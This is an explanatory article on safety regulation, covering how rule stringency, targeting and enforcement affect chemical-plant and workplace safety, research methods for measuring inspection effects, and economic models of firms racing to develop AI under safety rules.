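# Safety regulation: what strictness, targeting and enforcement achieve, and how government rules compare with company policies

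## What do strict, targeted and mandatory mean in safety regulation?

Safety regulation uses rules to reduce the harm that dangerous products, workplaces and technologies do to people. Governments write these rules for factories, buildings, cars, aircraft, banks and, more recently, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Firms and their trade associations also write safety rules, sometimes to go further than the law and sometimes to try to prevent new laws. Whether a rule reduces harm depends on how strict it is, whom it targets and whether anyone can enforce it, and each of these can mean more than one thing.

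Suppose a chemical plant employs 60 people and keeps 15,000 pounds (about 6,800 kilograms) of a flammable solvent in pressurised vessels. A leak might injure one worker, or the vapour might ignite and destroy the plant and the houses nearby. Two federal agencies regulate this danger in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public outside the plant.

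### Stringency

A rule's stringency combines how much it demands with the likelihood and size of the penalty for breaking it. A limit of 10 parts of solvent vapour per million parts of air is more demanding than a limit of 50. But managers who weigh the cost of compliance will also consider how likely an inspector is to find a breach and how much it would then cost them. If a legislature cut the limit from 50 to 10 but also dismissed half the inspectors, the rule could become less stringent overall because inspectors would be less likely to find a breach.

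In the United States, the average penalty for a serious safety violation is well below the legal maximum. OSHA (2026), published in May, lets the agency propose up to $16,550 for a serious violation and up to $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. Since July 2025, employers with up to 25 workers have qualified for a 70 percent reduction based on size; the previous limit was 10 workers. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal year 2025, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*.

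The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, calculates that OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. Dividing the average penalty by 191 gives an expected fine of about $25 a year for a serious violation at an average workplace. This estimate is crude, because the federation campaigns for more inspectors, visits cluster in dangerous industries, and firms also fear lawsuits and lost production. Still, the maximum fine in a statute is a poor guide to how strict a rule is. The chance of a visit can also change while the rules stay the same. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 sixteen months later, a drop of 13 percent.

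Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty on the firm that receives it, and general deterrence is the effect of the threat of a penalty on other firms. A researcher who follows only the plants that paid fines will miss general deterrence.

### Targeting

In one sense, targeting means choosing which firms, activities and dangers a rule covers. The main American rule on chemical-plant accidents, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR (the government's online collection of federal regulations), applies above set quantities. For flammable liquids the threshold is 10,000 pounds in one location, so the rule covers the example plant but not a neighbour with 9,000 pounds of the same solvent, however carelessly the neighbour operates. Quantity is a rough measure of danger, but an inspector can verify it. The rule also exempts shops, oil and gas drilling, and remote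 sites where nobody normally works.

Coverage can also depend on a firm's safety record. EPA's 2024 rules required plants that had reported accidents to undergo a third-party audit, a check by a body other than the firm or the government. In February 2026, the agency proposed ending this requirement or limiting it to plants with two accidents in five years, according to AIHA (2026), an association of occupational health specialists.

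Targeting also means choosing which of the firms covered by a rule to inspect. OSHA's *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017) sets out how the agency does this for chemical plants. OSHA compiles lists from EPA filings, past violations and local knowledge, and sorts the sites into categories. Chemical manufacturers receive about 45 percent of the planned inspections, and sites that use ammonia for refrigeration about 25 percent. Each local office then works through its lists in random order. OSHA removes plants it has inspected under the programme in the past three years, and also members of its Voluntary Protection Programs, which are workplaces whose safety management it has approved. It can still inspect a plant that is not on the list, including a member of the voluntary programs, after a complaint or an accident.

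For most other workplaces with 20 or more employees, OSHA uses injury records to target inspections. Its criteria, according to OSHA's *US Department of Labor updates inspection program* (2025), include high and rising injury rates, failure to submit figures, and rates markedly below the industry average, presumably because a very low rate may result from poor record-keeping.

### From internal policy to government rule

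A mandatory rule is a legal requirement that a public authority can enforce with penalties. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* likewise distinguishes regulations, which are binding commands, from voluntary guidelines. Several arrangements fall between a company's own rules and a direct government order, and the example plant could be subject to all of them at once.

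| Arrangement | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The firm | The firm's own managers | The firm, at any time | Whatever the firm decides, which may be nothing |
| Industry code | A trade association | The association, or a consultant it hires | The association's board; a member can also quit | Pressure from other members; at most, expulsion |
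| Promise to a government | The firm, or the firm and officials together | Officials, as far as the firm has agreed | The firm can withdraw | Bad publicity or loss of official recognition; no fine for the breach itself |
| Legally required safety plan | The firm writes the plan; the law fixes what it must contain | The firm and government inspectors | The firm can revise the plan; only the state can lift the duty to have one | Fines and orders to correct the fault |
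| Direct government rule | A legislature or agency | Government inspectors | The legislature or agency, through a public procedure | Fines, orders and, in grave cases, prosecution |

An internal policy might require the plant's operators to stop production when pressure in a vessel exceeds a set limit. AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on the severe risks of their most capable models, began as internal policies of this kind.

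Industry codes are a form of self-regulation, in which firms or their trade association set and police the rules without government penalties. The best-known example in chemicals is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. The association made adopting the code a condition of membership, but membership is voluntary. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first the code had no deadline and only a hired consultant knew how far each firm had got. When the association later pressed firms that had fallen behind, some reportedly resigned. The association says it has expelled no one. From 1994 it offered outside verification, which could confirm that a plant had a documented plan for an event such as a transport accident but did not assess whether the plan would work.

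Joining the Voluntary Protection Programs is close to making a promise to a government. A plant joins by choice and can leave. In return for maintaining its safety management, it gets official recognition and comes off the list for planned inspections. It must still obey the general law, and an inspector who comes after an accident can penalise violations of that law as at any other plant.

Government rules are harder to change than company policies. An owner can rewrite an internal policy in a day without telling anyone. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the proposal to loosen the chemical-accident rules, had to go through a public procedure. The agency published its reasons and cost estimates on 24 February, scheduled a hearing for 10 March and invited written comments until 10 April. Courts can review the outcome. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane still expected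 the final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). This slowness makes it harder for a regulator to drop a precaution as soon as it becomes inconvenient, but it also keeps outdated rules in force.

### Three ways to write a requirement

A prescriptive standard specifies the precaution a firm must take, such as fitting a particular type of valve to the plant's solvent vessels. A performance standard specifies the result, such as keeping the plant's emissions below a certain level, and lets the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation requires a firm to write, follow and document its own safety plan. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), define it as directing organisations to plan towards public goals while leaving them flexibility in how to reach them. The process safety rule is an example,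 since it requires the plant to analyse its own hazards and renew the analysis at least every five years.

Inspectors need different skills and tools to check compliance with each of these designs. Anyone with some training can see whether the valve is there. Checking an emissions limit requires reliable measurement, and checking a hazard analysis requires someone who can tell a serious analysis from one written only to satisfy the rule.

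The National Academies point out that these labels can mislead. "Prescriptive" often sounds like a criticism and "performance-based" like praise. Some professionals also use "performance-based" for rules about management systems, though such rules are prescriptive in that they tell firms how to manage themselves. Many legal systems also back their detailed rules with a general duty, such as American employers' duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. None of these designs is inherently stricter than the others, since a prescriptive rule may only require a valve that costs almost nothing, while a performance-based limit on emissions may force a plant to close.

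### Why the effects are hard to measure

Comparing inspected plants with uninspected ones is not a reliable way to test whether inspections prevent injuries. Accidents and complaints attract inspectors, so the inspected plants would probably have more injuries, and inspections would look harmful even if every visit prevented an injury. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who is in them and not from what was done to them.

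Voluntary schemes have the same problem, often in reverse. A plant with good safety management can join at little extra cost, so members may have fewer accidents than other plants even if the scheme changes nothing. But Nash suggests that firms with poor records may use industry codes to deflect scrutiny. If they do, comparing members with non-members would make the code look worse than it is.

Injury counts have a further weakness, because firms record most of them. The AFL-CIO, in figures reproduced by Georgetown University, estimates the true toll in American private industry at 5.0 to 7.5 million work-related injuries and illnesses a year and describes underreporting as widespread. Constant underreporting would do little damage to a study, but regulation can change how much firms report. After an inspector reviews its injury log, a plant may start to record every cut and burn, so its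 figures rise while the work becomes safer. A firm that knows high injury rates attract inspectors has a reason to record fewer injuries.

### How researchers deal with selection

The cleanest remedy is random assignment. If a lottery decides which plants are inspected and the groups are large, careful and careless plants will be about equally common in both. A later difference in injuries that is too big to be due to chance must then come from the inspections. Researchers seldom get to run such lotteries, but an agency may run one for its own reasons. For example, a researcher could use OSHA's randomly ordered lists of chemical plants to compare plants near the top with plants further down. This would be a natural experiment, in which chance or an outside rule decides who is treated.

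Where there is no lottery, a researcher can compare changes over time in two groups. Suppose a new rule covers plants above a certain size, and their injuries fall from 6 to 4 per 100 workers. Over the same years, injuries fall from 5 to 4 per 100 workers at similar plants just below that size, which serve as the control group. The rate fell by 1 more at the covered plants, so the estimated effect of the rule is 1 fewer injury per 100 workers. Looking only at the covered plants would have doubled this estimate. The method is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

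That assumption fails easily when an agency picks plants because they have just had a bad year. Some were merely unlucky, and their figures will improve the next year whether or not the agency visits. The control group therefore needs to have had an equally bad year.

Instrumental variables help when chance influences who is treated but does not fully decide it. Imagine that 60 percent of the plants in the top half of a random list receive an inspection. In the bottom half 10 percent receive one anyway, after complaints. Comparing inspected with uninspected plants would bring the selection effect back, since the plants with complaints are probably the troubled ones. The researcher compares the two halves of the list instead. If injuries average 4.6 per 100 workers in the top half and 5.0 in the bottom half, then 50 percentage points more inspections went with 0.4 fewer injuries, and the estimated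 effect of an inspection is

0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 fewer injuries per 100 workers.

The place on the list is the "instrument". It must affect injuries only by changing the chance of an inspection. That is a safe assumption for a random number, but less safe for the substitutes researchers use when they have no lottery, such as a plant's distance from the inspectors' office, because remote plants may differ in other ways. The result also applies only to plants whose inspection depended on the instrument, so it is weak evidence about plants that would have been inspected anyway.

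None of these methods solves the problem of rare disasters. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report from the Transportation Research Board of the National Academies, acknowledges that a rule's effect is inherently hard to assess when the failures it should prevent are rare. Suppose 500 unregulated plants each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and a rule halves that chance at 500 others. Over ten years, one would expect five catastrophes in the unregulated group and two or three in the regulated one. But in almost one such decade in four, the regulated plants would have at least as many catastrophes as the others by chance. Researchers therefore tend to count smaller events, such as injuries, leaks and violations, but these are evidence about disasters only if both have the same causes.

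EPA justifies its 2026 proposal partly by saying that no specific data show that certain current requirements have reduced, or would reduce, the number of accidental releases. It expects the changes to save about $235 million to $240 million a year. It is reasonable to ask for proof that an expensive precaution works, but for the worst accidents, the data would probably be missing even if the requirements worked.

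## When should a legal requirement make firms safer, and when can it backfire?

If the data cannot show whether a rule prevents disasters, the case for it has to rest partly on reasoning about how firms behave. The usual argument for enforced safety requirements has three premises:

1. A firm bears only part of the harm that its accidents cause.
2. Competition punishes a firm that spends more on safety than its rivals do.
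3. A rule backed by a real penalty makes carelessness expensive, and does so for all competitors at once.

It follows that firms will take more care under such a rule than they would on their own. But each premise can fail, and economists have built models in which a rule that looks sensible wastes money or reduces safety. Most of this work is theoretical and relies on simplified assumptions, though there are a few laboratory experiments.

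### What a precaution is worth to the firm

Suppose a precaution costs a firm $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The firm would bear $100 million of the loss, and its workers, its neighbours and taxpayers would bear the rest.

Gain to the firm: 0.5% × $100 million = $0.5 million

Gain to society: 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million

The precaution's benefit to society is two and a half times its cost, but the firm would lose $1.5 million by taking it. A firm that cares only about profit therefore declines, even if its managers fully understand the danger. The precaution would not pay for itself until the firm's own share of the loss reached $400 million.

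A fine can close the gap. The firm will comply if

chance of detection × fine ≥ $2 million − $0.5 million = $1.5 million.

If the authorities have a 10 percent chance of noticing that the precaution is missing, the fine must be at least $15 million, and if the chance is 1 percent, it must be at least $150 million. OSHA's maximum of about $165,000 for a wilful violation would not make this firm take the precaution even if detection were certain.

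The reasoning comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), which applies the economics of choice to all kinds of lawbreaking, including tax evasion and white-collar crime. On this view, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the punishment. Detection requires paying for inspectors and courts, while a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy would be to inspect very rarely and impose enormous fines.

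That policy soon reaches a limit, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If the firm in the example has assets of $100 million, no fine can make up for a detection chance below 1.5 percent. A legal cap on fines has the same effect, so the size of the fines in AI laws matters. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his theory, this would mean that offenders like taking risks.

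The formula treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but managers make the decisions, and their pay may depend on profits. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, show that pay contracts often undermine penalties on the company and even penalties on its managers. They also find that reducing penalties for firms that report their own misconduct or set up compliance programmes can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. In the example, a one-third discount on the $15 million fine would reduce the expected penalty to $1 million, and the firm would again skip the precaution unless the compliance programme made detection more likely.

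### Could lawsuits do the same job?

Courts can also make a firm pay for the harm it causes. If the firm expected to pay the full $1 billion after an accident, it would value the precaution at $5 million and take it even without a rule requiring it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

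The example firm fails the second test if it has only $100 million. A much richer firm might still skip the precaution if it expected victims to win compensation only one time in three. Its expected payment would then be $333 million, less than the $400 million needed to make the precaution worthwhile.

Regulators may also lack the information to set the right rule for each plant. Suppose that at a second plant the same precaution would cut the risk only from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. It would cost $2 million but save society only $1 million, so a uniform rule would waste money there. The plant's managers may know this when the regulator does not. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that neither liability nor regulation alone achieves the right level of care in these conditions, and that using both is generally better. He argues that activities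 with significant hazards to health or the environment are among those that call for direct constraints.

For large AI companies, inability to pay for harm may be a smaller problem than not being held liable for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause, at least in the traditional sense. A large enough catastrophe would still exceed any company's assets. The paper also considers these developers unlikely to be held liable under current rules for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because victims would struggle to prove which system caused the harm.

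### Why do firms comply when fines are small?

The expected-penalty formula seems to predict far more lawbreaking than there is. In *Regulatory Dealing*, Heyes and Rickman note that firms regulated by the EPA comply a significant part of the time, even though the agency rarely pursues the violations it observes and the expected penalty for a firm it does pursue is small compared with the cost of compliance.

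The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. A regulator can divide firms into a lenient group and a strict group, which faces more inspections and heavier fines, and move firms between them according to what inspectors find. Suppose compliance costs a firm $1.5 million a year. In the lenient group, inspectors visit one year in ten, and a violator pays nothing but moves to the strict group. There, inspectors visit every second year on average. They fine violators $2 million and send compliant firms back to the lenient group.

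A firm that always violates will end up in the strict group permanently and pay an average of $1 million a year, which is still less than always complying would cost. But a firm can do better by complying only while it is in the strict group. It will then spend about one-sixth of its time there, and its costs will average $0.25 million a year. The expected fine in the strict group is lower than the cost of compliance, but the firm still complies there because complying gets it out of the group.

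Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this mechanism in a laboratory, where participants moved between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, a pattern that fitted a simple model of people who do not calculate perfectly.

Heyes and Rickman suggest instead that the agency makes deals, tolerating violations in some places to get more compliance in others. The average fine could also understate the threat of punishment for breaking the most important rules, if an agency ignores trivial breaches and prosecutes serious ones.

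Some managers comply because they want to obey the law or cooperate with regulators, and a weak rule can also backfire by undermining these motives. *Certainty of Punishment*, which deals with environmental enforcement, cites a substantial literature in which financial incentives, particularly small ones, displace such motives. A manager who once complied out of duty may come to see a small fine as the price of not complying. In the environmental studies the paper cites, explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance.

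### Does competition punish the careful?

The best-known model of the second premise comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

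A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

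s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. Teams' knowledge of their capabilities tends to increase the danger. If the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks.

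Armstrong and colleagues do not include a regulator in their model, but their assumptions imply that forcing both hostile teams to choose a safety level of at least s = 0.9 would cut the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 10 percent. Each team would still win half the races, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. Both would therefore welcome the rule, even though neither would follow it alone. If the rule covered only one team, the other would choose a safety level of about 0.75 and win about 64 percent of the races. The chance of disaster would then be about 20 percent, well below the level without regulation but twice as high as when the rule covers both teams.

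These results depend on the assumptions that only the first team gets the prize and that safety always slows a team down. Later models give different results. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. The firms can sustain a pattern in which the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research and waits for either the research or its rival to catch up. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises their results, high risk rules out perpetual racing in this model, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, by contrast, ignorance of capabilities made everyone safer. A rule that forces developers to disclose their capabilities could therefore help in Fudenberg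 and Koh's model but do harm in Armstrong's.

Competition can make firms more careful if customers notice accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that build products on the same AI model and lose money when the model gives bad advice or toxic answers. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. But stronger competition can also shrink profits, which leaves firms less reason to invest. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the result does not address Armstrong and colleagues' worry.

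In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants competed in a simple race. They repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted more safe choices at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

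Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind may have had the same effect, but the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new experiment. If firms behave similarly, making an already large penalty larger may achieve little, while stopping one firm from taking shortcuts could also make its competitors more careful.

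### How a weak rule can lower safety

Many AI products pass through two firms. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and another firm, the adapter, refines it for a use such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine which of the two a safety rule should bind. Their model has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the adapter or both. Penalties are so strict that nobody breaks the rule.
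2. The developer and the adapter bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer's share is δ.
3. The developer chooses the performance and safety of its model, or walks away.
4. The adapter chooses how much to improve on both, or walks away. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

Revenue depends on the final product, and each firm pays for its own improvements. The simplest version leaves out performance. If β₀ is the safety of the developer's model and β₁ the safety of the final product, then

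developer's profit = δ r β₁ − c₀ β₀²

adapter's profit = (1 − δ) r β₁ − c₁ (β₁ − β₀)²,

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the firms' costs. Because costs rise with the square of the improvement, each further step is more expensive than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and stops there, because the cost of going further would exceed its half of the extra revenue. The adapter adds another 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

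Now the regulator requires the adapter, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. If the developer does nothing, the adapter has to supply all 0.49 itself. It collects 0.245 in revenue and spends 0.240, so staying in the market is barely profitable. The developer collects 0.245 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Without the rule, the developer would have earned less by not investing, because the adapter would have raised safety only to 0.25. The rule backfires because it forces the adapter to make up for the safety the developer no longer provides.

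Lower floors can do more harm. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, because the developer gains by doing nothing whenever half the floor exceeds 0.1875. A floor below 0.375 has no effect. The results below all use the same formulas, with revenue split equally.

| Floor for developer | Floor for adapter | Safety of developer's model | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
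|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the 0.49 case, the regulator announces the rule, and the firms then choose the revenue split that maximises their combined profit. The developer gets 88 percent of the revenue and the adapter makes no profit, but final safety is again 0.49.

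They prove that, if costs are quadratic, then for every split in which both firms get a share, some safety floor backfires. When the floor is only slightly below the safety level the market would reach anyway, the developer can save a substantial cost by letting safety fall to the floor, and it loses almost no revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way, so a regulator who wants to avoid this needs to know roughly how safe products would be without the rule.

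A strict floor on the adapter alone raises safety to 1.00 in the example, but the developer leaves the adapter with most of the work and none of the profit. Adding a floor of 0.50 for the developer divides the work evenly and lowers the total cost, because two moderate improvements cost less than a small one and a very large one. Both firms then earn 0.25, which is more than they earn without any rule, and the product is twice as safe as it would be without one.

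The firms could not achieve this through a private agreement. Once the developer had invested, the adapter would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.50. The developer would foresee this and invest less too. The rule makes each firm's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their industry. They also prove that, for any shared split, raising both firms slightly above their unregulated levels can benefit both.

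Safety floors can also backfire when firms choose performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 such games by computer and found that this happened where the adapter's floor was just below the safety level firms would choose without regulation and the developer's was low or absent. When only the adapter faced a floor, the developer tended to invest in performance alone and leave safety to the adapter. In an example with three adapters in different fields, a floor for adapters alone made two of the three products less safe.

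The result depends on several assumptions. The developer moves first and can rely on the adapter to make up any shortfall in safety. The adapter cannot switch to a safer supplier, and the contract does not tie the developer's share to the safety of its model. If adapters could choose among several developers, one that stopped investing in safety might lose its customers. Another assumption is that a unit of safety added late is as good as one built in from the start, which may not be true of dangerous abilities that an AI model acquires in training.

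Tsoy's model shows how much such details matter. It also has a single developer that moves first, but the developer bargains after investing, so safer technology can command a higher fee. Adapters compete with one another, and investments in safety bring diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, a weak floor on the adapters has no effect and a stricter one never reduces safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. But a floor that is too strict may still lead adapters to give up the technology or drive the developer out of the market.

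Neither model has any supporting data, so together they are a reason to check whether a law could backfire when it puts the whole burden on adapters, but not a reason to expect weak rules to do harm in general.

### Voluntary commitments with penalties

A rule can also be too strict for the danger it addresses. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two teams compete for a large prize. Developing safely costs money and limits a team to speed 1. Skipping safety is free and raises the speed to s, but if a team that skipped it wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

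Suppose unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5). If the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, the teams gain more from the extra speed than they lose to disasters. At 30 percent, for example, being unsafe yields 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, slightly more than the 1 they would get by being safe. Above 78 percent, teams tend to choose safety on their own. Between these two levels, they would be better off if both were safe, but each is tempted to be unsafe. Sanctions are useful only in this range.

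A sanction on all unsafe development also suppresses it where the risk is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. The regulator could avoid this by punishing unsafe development only where the risk is high, but when a technology is new, nobody may know how large the risk is.

Their alternative lets each team offer, before the race, to develop safely. The commitment takes effect only if both teams agree. If a team then breaks it, the other team or an outside institution punishes that team by slowing it down. A team that never committed can take risks without punishment.

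Han and colleagues simulated populations in which teams copy strategies that do well. When the risk was low, most teams made no safety commitment and developed unsafely. In much of the middle range, the most common strategy was to commit, develop safely with partners who also committed, punish cheats, and develop unsafely against anyone who refused to commit, so that refusing gave no head start. When the risk was high, most teams developed safely without any commitment. The results were similar whether the other team or an institution did the punishing. But if punishing a cheat slowed the punisher down as much as the cheat, some teams made commitments and broke them.

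This supports one kind of voluntary arrangement, in which firms choose whether to join but face a penalty if they break their commitment. Han and colleagues propose using legal contracts to enforce it. An AI company's internal policy carries no such enforceable penalty.

The model also leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the first premise of the case for regulation. It assumes that a disaster harms only the teams that took the risk. Suppose a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to half the value of the prize. At a 30 percent risk, unsafe development would then be worth 1.5 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.83 to society, less than the 1 from safe development. The teams would still value it at 1.05, so they would have no reason to commit to safe development.

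## Do inspections and penalties reduce injuries?

Most studies of American workplace inspections find that injuries fall afterward, with estimates ranging from about 5 to 25 percent. The evidence that inspections can reduce injuries is fairly good, but it is much less clear whether fines are the reason. Inspections are rare and fines are small, so inspections would achieve little if managers weighed only expected fines.

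### The California natural experiment

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched each of 409 selected firms with a firm in the same industry and region that the agency had not inspected in the previous two years. If several firms qualified, the study used the one closest in number of employees. Every firm had a single site and at least ten employees.

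The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because an inspection can change how much a firm records in its own injury log. For example, Levine told Congress in 2012 that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s.

The table shows how the inspected firms changed relative to the control firms. The published confidence intervals for injuries and injury costs fit the main estimates only if the intervals are in logarithms, so the table shows them converted to percentages.

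| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Injuries stayed lower for at least five years, the longest period studied. Injury costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, which suggests that inspections prevented expensive injuries in particular. But both confidence intervals are wide enough to include either a large benefit or a very small one.

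The evidence that inspections did not harm business is stronger for jobs than for sales. A loss of more than 0.5 percent of jobs is unlikely, but the study could have missed an 8 percent fall in sales. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms and 5.6 percent of the control firms had closed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Levine estimates that each inspection saved roughly $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings over five years. This assumes that all injury costs fell by 26 percent. If they fell by only 9.4 percent, as the number of injuries did, the estimate would be about $86,000.

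The study falls short of a randomised controlled trial, although Levine described it to Congress as one. CLEAR, the US Labor Department's service for reviewing research, notes that the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they chose control firms from all uninspected firms. Some of these may have been on the inspection list but not visited, since inspectors had some discretion. CLEAR therefore rates the evidence as moderate. Because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, CLEAR is confident that inspections caused at least part of the difference.

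The study also does not establish why inspections helped. Firms may have corrected the cited violations, learned from the inspectors, or paid more attention to safety, and only the first of these depends much on penalties.

### Results from other settings

A federal programme provides a similar test without a lottery. OSHA used to target workplaces whose injury rates exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, but were more likely to be inspected. Li and Singleton (2019) compared the two groups in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. In their 2017 draft, they estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries serious enough to require time off, lighter duties or a transfer. That is a substantial reduction, given that the cutoff for the programme's main list in 2008 was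 11 such injuries per 100 workers. The effect was clearest in manufacturing.

In an experiment on home-care services in Norway, Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 municipalities to receive an inspection, a workshop with inspectors, or neither. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* found that neither the inspections nor the workshops had a statistically significant effect on employees' health or sick leave. But only 42 percent of employees answered the first questionnaire, most of those later dropped out, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the follow-up period.

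The complaints measured in the Norwegian study, such as back pain and anxiety, are also harder to change because they often have causes outside work. Inspectors visited the services' offices but not the homes where employees lifted patients. An exhausting work schedule is harder to spot and correct than a missing machine guard, so the California result may not apply to this kind of harm.

### Why two reviews reached different verdicts

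Two systematic reviews, which search for and grade all the research on a question, covered much of the same period but reached different conclusions. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) screened 11,947 search results and kept 43 studies. It found strong evidence that inspections ending in a citation or penalty reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015).

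In 2013 Cochrane, an organisation best known for reviewing medical research, published *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a review of 23 studies. It concludes that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but probably not in the short term. It rates the evidence as low to very low quality and the effect of fines as uncertain.

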